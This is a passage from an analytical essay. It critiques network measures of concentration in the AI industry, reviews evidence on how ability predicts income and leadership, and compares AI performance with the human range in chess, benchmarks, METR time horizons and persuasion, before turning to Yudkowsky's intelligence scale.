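| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 | 28 |

The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squared shares, and 1 divided by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would be just as concentrated. Four companies with 25% each give 4, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give 1.9. On this measure, ties in computing power and hardware are as concentrated as they would be if 18 companies held equal shares of them.

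Some of the concentration comes from the way the researchers searched. The 15 companies with the most ties, led by Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, were all among the 36 that the search started from. If each of the other 3,641 companies had exactly one tie, always to one of the 36, and the 36 shared these ties equally, the top 10% would have 55% of all ties, and the equivalent number of equal companies would be about 143. The real network is clearly more concentrated than that, but the sensible baseline for the top 10%'s 80% share is 55% rather than 10%. A search that started from chipmakers or hospitals would have found different companies at the centre. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is densest around the large model developers.

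They also conclude that concentration is rising, because the Gini and the top 10%'s share have trended upwards since late 2023. But they report that the equivalent number of equal companies has also trended upwards, which indicates less concentration. Both can happen when many small companies enter. If ten companies have ten ties each and 90 newcomers arrive with one tie each, the top 10%'s share rises from 10% to 53% and the Gini from 0 to 0.43. The equivalent number also rises, from 10 to 33, because each of the original ten now has a smaller share of the total. The figures therefore show a growing number of companies with few ties, and are not good evidence that the leading companies are increasing their dominance.

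Counts of ties don't measure market share either, because in this data a small pilot project counts as much as ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on NVIDIA chips in 2026. Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. Weighting ties by money would be difficult because the amounts in public reports often conflict. In February 2026, for example, some articles reported an NVIDIA investment in OpenAI of up to $100 billion, while others reported one of roughly $20 billion.

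Counting ties also doesn't show who holds computing power. A developer could rent a huge number of chips under one contract, while a cloud company could rent out a few chips to each of a hundred customers and have a hundred times as many ties. Measuring computing power would require multiplying the number of chips by their speed, which gives a ratio scale, and deciding whether to credit the chips to the company that owns them or the one that rents them from the owner.

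A company with few ties can also be hard to replace. Cen and colleagues scored each organisation by how far upstream it is, with high scores for those that supply others and low scores for those that mainly buy. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC scored highest, though it isn't among the 15 companies with the most ties. Many other companies depend on it indirectly, because it makes the chips that NVIDIA designs.

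The United States came last on the same score, with its federal agencies and military close to it, because governments mostly appear in the data as customers. Yet the US government can forbid exports of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China, and ByteDance's $14 billion purchase depended on whether NVIDIA would be allowed to sell them there.

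## How far ability predicts income and position

Rankings of countries and companies don't show whether the people in charge of them are unusually able. If ability usually led to wealth and office, the spread of ability would be some guide to the spread of power. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have tested whether it does by comparing people's test scores with what became of them years later.

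### Test scores and later success

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reprints Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis of studies from Western countries. Most participants took an intelligence test before age 25, and researchers recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later. A correlation of 0 between test scores and later success would mean that high and low scorers did equally well on average, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predicted success perfectly.

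| Outcome | People | Correlation with test score | Typical rank of someone 2 SD above average on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 84,828 | 0.56 | 87th percentile |
| Occupation | 72,290 | 0.43 | 81st percentile |
| Income | 58,758 | 0.20 | 66th percentile |

The last column follows from the correlations if test scores and outcomes, suitably rescaled, follow normal curves. The correlation with income is 0.20, so someone 2 SD above average on the test (an IQ of 130) will typically have an income 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 SD above average, which is higher than about 66% of incomes. About a third of people with an IQ of 130 would still earn less than the median, and 2.5% would be in the top 1%.

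Strenze corrected the correlations for measurement error, so unreliable tests are not the main reason that the correlation with income is low. When people take an intelligence test twice or report their income twice, the two results typically correlate at 0.83. Measurement error in both would reduce a true correlation of 0.20 to an observed 0.17.

Parental income correlates with income as strongly as test scores do, at 0.20, which raises the question of why the scores predict income. Strenze describes three possible explanations. Abler people may solve more problems at work. Well-off parents may help their children get both higher scores and better jobs, or colleges and employers may select people by their scores. Ability usually still predicts success after researchers allow for the parents' education, occupation and income, so family background can't be the whole explanation. There is very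 little research on selection by test score.

Newer estimates of the link between ability and success vary a lot, evidently depending on the time and place. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two groups of Americans at age 29. One extra standard deviation of ability went with 8.2% more income in Project Talent, which tested high-school students in 1960, and with 34% more in a survey of people born around 1960. In Norway, by contrast, *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* reports that the link between ability and education weakened among men born between 1950 and 1991.

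Economists who study the harm from lead poisoning estimate how much each lost IQ point reduces earnings. The estimates in *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* range from about 1% to 2.4% per point. Compounded over 30 points, these estimates imply that someone with an IQ of 130 would earn between 1.35 and 2 times as much as someone with an IQ of 100. That advantage is large for one person but tiny compared with the nearly 50,000-fold gap between the world's top earners and its poorer half.

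### Swedish politicians and chief executives

Samples of a few thousand people contain hardly any ministers or heads of large companies. Swedish registers include more of them, because for decades the military tested nearly every man at about 18. *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, which later used the cognitive test, describes four parts with 40 questions each. The military converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9, with steps of half a standard deviation, and the top 4% of men got a 9. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated their emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

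*Who Becomes A Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to the careers of Swedish politicians. The registers include about 53,000 politicians who won office. Municipal politicians were, on average, significantly smarter and better leaders than the population, and the advantage remained when they were compared with people from similar families. The leadership comparison is less complete than the intelligence comparison because the military rated leadership only for men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test.

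In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used records of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The table shows where the median chief executive of a large company (assets above $1.3 billion) ranked among all the men.

| Measure | Share of men who ranked lower |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability (the psychologist's rating) | 92% |
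| Combination of all three | 95% |
| Pay | 99.9% |

More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than this executive. Some of them preferred medicine or research, but about 18,000 worked in management, and hardly any of those ran a large company.

The scores still made a difference to a man's chances. The ratios that Adams and colleagues report imply that only about 140 men, or 1 in 9,000, were large-company chief executives. Of these executives, 17% had the top cognitive score of 9, so about 1 in 2,100 men with that score reached such a post. That is about four times the rate among all men, though still very low.

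The traits explain even less of the pay. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12.5 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions in the comparison. Someone with the same three traits but an ordinary job would have earned about 1.3 times as much as those men, which leaves a factor of 9.7 unexplained. Adams and colleagues attribute 10% of the pay gap to the traits, measured on a logarithmic scale.

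The test, like Wechsler's, has a low ceiling, but this could hide exceptional ability only among the 17% of large-company executives who scored 9, the maximum. If all of them were a full SD abler than their scores suggest, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.17 SD. The ceiling is a bigger problem for comparing the ablest few with one another.

### Whether ability levels off among top earners

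Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on military tests of cognitive ability. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

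Finnish records don't have this plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with military tests and average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Below the richest tenth, the Finnish curve closely resembles the Swedish one. Within that tenth, it gets steeper. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings ranked on average at about the 68th percentile on the tests, while the top 1% of earners ranked at about the 80th.

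Terviö's Finnish data make a coarse test scale an unlikely reason for the Swedish plateau. The records contain detailed scores as well as the nine-point scale, and using the detailed scores barely changed the shape of the curve. He suggests that the two countries might separate wages from capital income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, but he calls the difference a mystery. A later study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports a steep rise at the top in both countries.

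The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden, but top earners' scores are fairly similar in all three countries. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners, and almost none of them had the lowest scores. A score 1 SD above the mean is an IQ of 115, which about one person in six exceeds. Strenze's correlation of 0.20 would predict an average of only about 0.5 SD above the mean for the top 1% of earners. The observed average may be higher partly because income averaged over many years is a better measure than a single report early in a career.

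According to Fortune (2023), Keuschnigg and his coauthors think that family resources or luck explain extreme success better than ability does. The plateau is weak evidence for this, because other talents could matter too. Adams and colleagues found that the psychologist's rating predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive score did.

A plateau is also consistent with high scorers being more likely to reach the top. Suppose 15% of the top 1% of earners score 9, and so do 15% of the earners just below them. Average ability could then be the same in both groups. But only 4% of all men score 9, so men with that score would still be nearly four times as likely as the average man to reach the top 1%.

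None of these studies covers the very rich. The top 1% of the Swedish sample is about 590 men, most of whom probably had well-paid jobs rather than great fortunes.

### Mathematically gifted children

The psychologist Julian Stanley began searching for mathematically gifted children in the early 1970s. He gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college admission test that American students normally take at about 17, because a test for their own age would have been too easy to tell the gifted children apart. The SAT could measure much higher levels of ability than the Swedish test. A child needed about 390 points in mathematics to be in the top 1% of the age group and about 700 to be in the top 1 in 10,000.

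Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski followed these children for decades. They and their colleagues divided the top 1% into quarters by score and found that the highest quarter later earned more doctorates and patents, published more scientific articles and more often had high incomes than the lowest quarter. Differences in ability therefore predict achievement even at levels where the Swedish military gave everyone the same score. In a similar group from Duke University's talent search, all in the top 1 in 10,000, 37% had a doctorate by age 40, compared with about 2% of Americans.

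These results fit the register studies better than they seem to, because inventing something or proving a theorem depends heavily on a person's own thinking, while becoming a chief executive also requires a board to choose them over thousands of other candidates. Terviö cites a Finnish study that found a similar pattern. About 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

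Few of the gifted children reached the top of a large organisation. When Lubinski and Benbow surveyed 1,650 of them in middle age, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Both rates are far above those of the general population.

The children were also not a random sample, since they or their parents had chosen to enter a talent search. A high score could bring special courses and encouragement, which could explain some of the later achievement. These opportunities are less likely to explain all the differences within the top 1%, because every child in the group had qualified as gifted.

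### How small gaps in talent produce large gaps in pay

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that people who are only somewhat abler than others can earn much more because of how many customers one person can serve. Customers will pay extra for quality because two mediocre surgeons, for example, can't replace one excellent surgeon. And some work, such as a recording, takes hardly any more effort to provide to a million people than to a thousand.

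Suppose listeners value one singer's performance at $10.50 and another's at $10. If both can sing only in halls with 1,000 seats and there are plenty of listeners, both fill their halls and the better singer earns 5% more. Now suppose they sell recordings that cost $2 each to make, and each of a million listeners buys one. The weaker singer can't charge less than $2 without losing money, so the better singer can charge just under $2.50 and sell to everyone. The better singer then makes nearly $500,000 and the weaker singer makes nothing, although neither voice has changed. Real markets are less extreme because listeners have different tastes and like variety.

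Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied similar reasoning to chief executives in 2008. In their model, an executive's talent raises a company's value by a percentage, so talent is worth more to a larger company. Suppose there are four companies and four executives, and each executive would make any company worth 0.1% more than the next-best executive would. The smallest company pays its executive $1 million.

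| Executive | Company's value | What the next-smaller company would pay extra | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | $5 billion | – | $1 million |
| C | $10 billion | $5 million | $6 million |
| B | $20 billion | $10 million | $16 million |
| A | $40 billion | $20 million | $36 million |

The $5 billion company pays D $1 million and would gain $5 million from having C instead, so the $10 billion company has to pay C at least $6 million to keep him. Each larger company has to match a higher rival bid in the same way. Executive A ends up with 36 times D's pay for being 0.3% better. If all four companies became ten times as valuable and nobody's talent changed, A's pay would rise to $351 million, while D's could stay at $1 million.

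Gabaix and Landier used actual pay and company values to estimate the talent gaps that would explain them. Pay rises roughly with the cube root of company size, and in their model the largest company is 250 times the size of the 250th. The best executive therefore earns about 6.3 times (the cube root of 250) as much as the 250th. But if the 250th company replaced its executive with the best one, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or $4 million for a company worth $25 billion.

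This tiny figure compares two of the most successful executives in the country, so it doesn't show that an average person could run the company nearly as well. It also depends on the assumption that companies compete for talent and can recognise it. Some economists think executives have enough influence over their boards to set their own pay. If so, part of the pay gap doesn't reflect talent, and the talent gap could be even smaller. If boards are bad at judging talent, the real differences could be larger than the ones they pay for. "Talent" in the model means whatever raises a company's value, and Adams and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify what that is.

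The Swedish records offer a partial check, because the military measured the men's traits long before their pay was set. Chief executives of large companies scored about two-thirds of an SD higher in cognitive and noncognitive ability than those of small companies, and earned nearly seven times as much. That fits the idea that modest differences in ability can go with large differences in pay, but the traits predict too little of the variation in pay to confirm the model. A ratio of incomes doesn't give a ratio of abilities under either model, because the same gap in talent earns more in a larger market.

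### Succeeding through other people

Almost everyone with a high position got it from other people, such as voters, party officials or a board. Test scores predict success at school better than success in dealing with others. In the meta-analyses that Strenze collects, intelligence correlates at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group and at only 0.07 with success in negotiations, though the second figure comes from only 862 people. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive, and found a weight of 58% for noncognitive ability, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

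People who reach such positions also depend on others to get things done. A brilliant chief executive might see the right strategy in an hour instead of a week, but thousands of employees still have to carry it out at their own speed. Raising the chief executive's ability can therefore affect the company less than the same improvement in every employee.

The correlations compare people who live at the same time under the same rules, so they can't show what would happen if everyone became more able. If all IQs rose by 15 points, someone at the 66th percentile of income could stay there while the whole country became much richer. The correlations also cover a narrow range of ability, since about 95% of people are within 2 SD of the average and nobody in the records could do all of a company's work alone. Within that range, and in labour markets where employers hire one person for one job, a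 more able person can expect a moderately higher income and a somewhat better chance of a powerful post.

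## AI systems measured against the human range

Tests designed for people have no score for someone far better than everyone who took them, but ratings in competitive games can keep rising past the human record because they are based on results against other players. Chess engines have been rated above every human for about twenty years, so chess provides a long record of how far machines have led the best person.

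### Chess ratings

Chess ratings use a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who leads by 400 points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−1), or 0.91, and one who leads by 800 has 1/(1 + 10^−2), or 0.99. A player who does better than expected gains points, and the opponent loses points. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a test item, and the zero of the rating scale is just as arbitrary.

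AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's chess rating at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. In July 2020, the best engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 3558. *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish with BLACK* gives ratings of 3862 for the engine Stockfish and 3822 for the engine Leela in a championship run by Chess.com.

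| Players | Gap in rating | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner against Carlsen | 2,082 | 1 point in 160,000 games |
| Carlsen against the best engine of 2020 | 676 | 1 point in 50 games |
| Carlsen against Stockfish at 3862 | 980 | 1 point in 280 games |

On these figures, the engines' lead over Carlsen is roughly a third to a half of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so a rating of 3500 may not represent the same strength for an engine as it would for a human.

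The comparison also treats every rating point as an equal amount of skill. If strength is instead defined as 10^(rating/400), an exponential scale like the one Rasch used for ratios, the 2020 engine's lead over Carlsen is about 48 times the human range.

The rules of a game can also limit how far one player can surpass another. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, Jonathan Schaeffer and his team showed in 2007 that both players in English draughts can guarantee a draw. No machine could beat an opponent who had learned how to do so, though it could still get better at beating everyone else. AI Impacts knows of no upper bound on performance at chess.

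### Giving up pieces

A strong chess player can offer odds, which means starting the game without one of their pieces. Odds matches show how much extra material makes up for a given lack of skill.

A knight's head start used to be more than enough for a grandmaster to beat a chess engine. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon describes losing the first game of a knight-odds match against the engine Komodo through a blunder but winning the match convincingly. Komodo Dragon's combined record in three such matches was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Leela's developers then trained a neural network specially for odds games. The table shows its results against the grandmasters Aleksandr Lenderman, Awonder Liang and Hikaru Nakamura. The results for Liang come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel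 Benjamin* (2025) and those for Nakamura from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Speed of play | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes each | 15 out of 18 |
| Liang | A knight | Mostly 3 minutes each | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes each | 9.5 out of 14 |
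| Nakamura | The queen | Bullet (even faster) | Half the points |

Liang was rated 2687, and *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* calls him the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from an engine. Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook than with an extra knight. By Elo's formula, Leela's score of 14 out of 16 at knight odds corresponds to a lead of about 340 points, and its 9.5 out of 14 at rook odds to about 130, so the bigger handicap reduced its lead by only about 200 points. The true reduction was probably larger, since Leela had better hardware in the rook match.

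People do better when they have time to think. Liang scored 2 out of 10 at three minutes each but 2.5 out of 4 in the other games. In November 2025, 19 strong players played Leela for prize money with 90 minutes each, and most of them had an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that an extra rook no longer guarantees a master a win, even at this speed.

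Material isn't a uniform unit of skill either. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that Leela would play rapid games at about a 2300 to 2500 level without a rook, so at that level a rook offsets 1,000 rating points or more. An extra rook would be worth much less between two beginners, because they constantly lose pieces by accident.

The odds matches also suggest that two engines with nearly equal ordinary ratings could have very different leads over people. If Lenderman was as strong as Komodo Dragon's opponents, the rise from a third of the points to five-sixths is worth 400 rating points. Leela's developers credit the specialised network for much of its improvement at odds. An engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between lost positions, while one trained for odds can steer towards positions in which people make mistakes.

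### How long machines took to cross the human range

Researchers at AI Impacts also estimated how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. They did this for Go (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa 2020), detecting the eye disease diabetic retinopathy (Johnson, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*), and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs (AI Impacts 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

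| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 (just below expert) | 2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are weak. The start date for chess comes from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source for it. In draughts, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 because Marion Tinsley, the best player in history, fell ill after six drawn games. Johnson says the crossing for eye disease took about ten years, but her own dates are twenty years apart.

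Chess engines' rate of improvement shows no obvious change at the point where they passed the human record. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with an engine rated 1631 in 1984. The best engine's rating rose by about 58 points a year from then until 2006, when it reached 2902 and passed the human record. It rose by about 47 points a year over the next 14 years.

The definition of the human range matters more than the exact dates. Go players measure differences in skill in handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player places at the start. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that each amateur grade is worth one stone and each professional grade a third of one. On that basis, a complete beginner is about 38 stones below the top professionals, while the nine professional grades together cover fewer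 than three stones. Much of the 38-stone range separates people who have just learned the rules from people who have practised for years. If everyone trained as hard as professionals, the range would be narrower, and machines would have crossed it in less time.

For ImageNet, the bottom of the human range was set by five people, including AI Impacts staff, who labelled between 74% and 89% of the pictures correctly. The top was set by one trained annotator with an error rate of 5.1%, which an AI system beat in 2015 with 4.5%. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, objects that many of the human errors concern fine distinctions such as breeds of dog. He cites a later study in which the median person correctly recognised 99% of objects and the best AI model 95%. If he is right, the AI systems' three-year progress from the bottom of this range to the top mostly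 reflects knowledge of breed names.

A task with two kinds of error, such as diagnosing eye disease, may not have a single crossing point. Doctors in Johnson's sources caught 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The 1996 program caught more cases (88%) but correctly cleared fewer healthy eyes (84%). StarCraft has a similar problem, because the result depends on whether the machine may give commands faster than a person physically can.

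Human performance can also improve. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and argue that AI has improved human play. When people improve by learning from AI, its lead over them looks smaller than it otherwise would.

AI systems have recently crossed the human range faster than they did before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cases with the best evidence and finds that systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts who had or were studying for doctorates in the subject scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, the best models had passed the experts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google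 DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, with days of computation and human help in translating the problems. In 2025, the company's system scored 35 points within the students' time limit.

These intervals aren't directly comparable with the 49 years for chess, since they start near expert level rather than beginner level. But chess engines took about 21 years to get from a rating of 1631, slightly better than an average player, to the top, so progress through the upper part of the range seems to have become much faster. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that most of its well-documented cases are board games, so some of the difference could come from the choice of tasks.

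### A scale based on everyone alive

Many AI benchmarks compare machines with whoever was available, such as graduate students. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose comparing them with the whole population of the world. The level of a task on their scale is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of all people who would succeed at the task and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3.

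Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate p. They took text-only questions from five sources:

- PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, mathematics and science tests for children of about 10 and 14
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests
- the reasoning test of UK Biobank, a health study of British adults
- ReliabilityBench, 401 questions that 189 British and American residents answered

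For each question, a model estimated what share of the world's population would answer correctly, given who had taken the test and how many of them got it right. For example, 19% of the PISA students solved a problem about a man's walking speed. To extend this figure to everyone, the model has to allow for people who never went to school and adults who have forgotten their algebra.

To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as older people or one country, and had them predict the rate for all test-takers. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Without a model, assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup gives average errors of about 7 and 13 points, so the models were useful on ICAR but hardly any help on TIMSS. For a group of countries that included Singapore, Finland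 and Egypt, the models' predictions had almost no correlation with the real results.

Even the good result on ICAR doesn't test the most important step, which is predicting how humanity as a whole would do. It tests predicting the full sample's results from the women's results, which is much easier. About three-quarters of the people in the original sample lived in the United States, and their average age was 26. Errors in the estimated share also matter more for harder tasks. If the true share is one in a thousand, the level is 3, but an estimate that is 0.03 too high would put the level at 1.5.

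Romero and colleagues then compared their estimates with an existing set of scales, in which a language model rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand. The designers of the scales had assumed that each extra level makes success ten times rarer. The new estimates give a different factor for each ability.

| Ability | One level up divides the share who succeed by |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 |
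| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 |

Going up three levels in volume makes success about 33,000 times rarer, while going up three levels in knowledge makes it about 130 times rarer. A machine at level 4 on both is therefore much further along the human range in volume than in knowledge. The bases are uncertain, because easy questions greatly outnumber hard ones and the lines for some abilities fit poorly, but comparing levels across abilities without this kind of correction would be a mistake.

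The scale has a maximum, however good the estimates become. With 8 billion people, the smallest share above zero is one in 8 billion, which gives a level of −log₁₀(1/8,000,000,000), or about 9.9. A task that nobody can do has p = 0 and therefore no level. Changing the base only changes the value of the maximum, to about 6.6 for base 32 and 14 for base 5. The finite population also limits IQ scores to about 195. The scale could show that a machine does everything the rarest human can, but not how much more it does.

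Romero and colleagues call the scale a ratio scale, and it has a true zero, where everyone succeeds. But it measures how few people can do a task, which doesn't always reflect how difficult the task is. Faroese has roughly 75,000 speakers, so a question about a common Faroese word would be at about level 5, though any child in the Faroe Islands could answer it. Romero and colleagues also point out that the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier for a machine to reach than if it were compared with healthy, educated adults.

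### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. As *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) explains, METR collected human completion times for 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, from people who knew the field but not the particular task. It then ran AI systems on the same tasks. A system usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A horizon of two hours refers to two hours of human work, which the system itself may finish in minutes.

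This scale can extend beyond what one person could do in a lifetime. A project that takes 100 engineers a year requires about 200,000 hours, more than two working lives, and a machine could in principle have a horizon that long. Hours also have a true zero, so ratios of horizons are meaningful. But the scale becomes less clear as tasks get longer, because one engineer working for 100 years might not produce what 100 engineers produce in one. A task that no number of people could complete has no length in human hours.

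In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a system solves most of the available tasks, researchers have little evidence of how long a task must be before the system fails half the time.

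The increase in time horizon from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270. Whether that means 270 times the capability again depends on the scale. Liu and colleagues fitted an item response model to the successes and failures of AI systems and found that people take 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of task difficulty. On their ability scale, a 270-fold longer horizon is a gain of only about seven units. They also estimated that horizons double about every six months, using several sets of tasks that METR had not timed. This supports the exponential trend but is not fully independent evidence, since they used METR's times to convert difficulty into hours.

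A success rate of one half is also too low for most work. Margondai and colleagues report that Toby Ord found METR's data fit an exponential decay model, in which a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. If a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours followed this model exactly, it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 5 hours and 99% on tasks of up to 14 minutes. People make mistakes on long projects too, so a fair comparison requires their success rates at each task length, which task times alone don't provide.

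Whether people or machines are ahead can also depend on how long both have to work. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research engineering problem. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents can work on much longer tasks, so the point at which experts overtake them has probably moved, but any single ratio between their scores would still depend on the time allowed.

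### Persuasion

Chess and software engineering are forms of "power to". Persuasion is closer to "power over" because it changes what other people do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This ratio is easier to interpret than a gap between two persuasion ratings, but it covers only one kind of request, and people who would give to a charity might refuse to change their vote. Dahl's measure also can't exceed 1, so if a canvasser already persuades 60% of people who would otherwise refuse, nobody can do three times as well. A larger advantage could come from the number of conversations, because a canvasser talks to one household at a time, while someone who controls an AI system can run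 as many conversations at once as they can afford.

### Whether AI ability fits on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to placing machines on a line from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so for any formula that produced a single score, there would be an equally plausible one that gave a very different result.

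National power indices have the same problem, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is worse for AI. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so one score helps predict the others. Machines work differently from people and have different strengths and weaknesses. A chess engine that plays far better than Carlsen can't navigate to city hall. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite.

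Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the argument to sceptics as well. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

No single number seems able to describe how far a machine is ahead of people overall, but ability may be less uneven within a group of similar tasks. Liu and colleagues gave each AI system a single ability score covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and office work. The difficulty of tasks on that scale predicted human completion times well, accounting for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of time on METR's tasks. A single score may therefore be a fair summary of a system's ability at computer work but a poor summary of its ability at kitchen work.

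The objection is weaker against the claim that a machine is ahead of people on everything, because such a machine would rank higher whatever the weights, as would a country that leads on every indicator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a machine is likely. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems are built differently, even if machines surpass us at most of what professors and graduate students do.

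## Arguments from human gaps to superintelligence

The best chess engines lead Magnus Carlsen by a third to a half of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner. Some writers expect a superintelligence to lead people by many times the whole human range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the best-known argument for this in 2008 with a drawing that people still argue about.

### The village idiot and Einstein

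Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale has a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. On Yudkowsky's own scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew a similar scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

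Yudkowsky argues that only minor tweaks separate Einstein from the village idiot, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He thinks the difference between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is much larger, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot.

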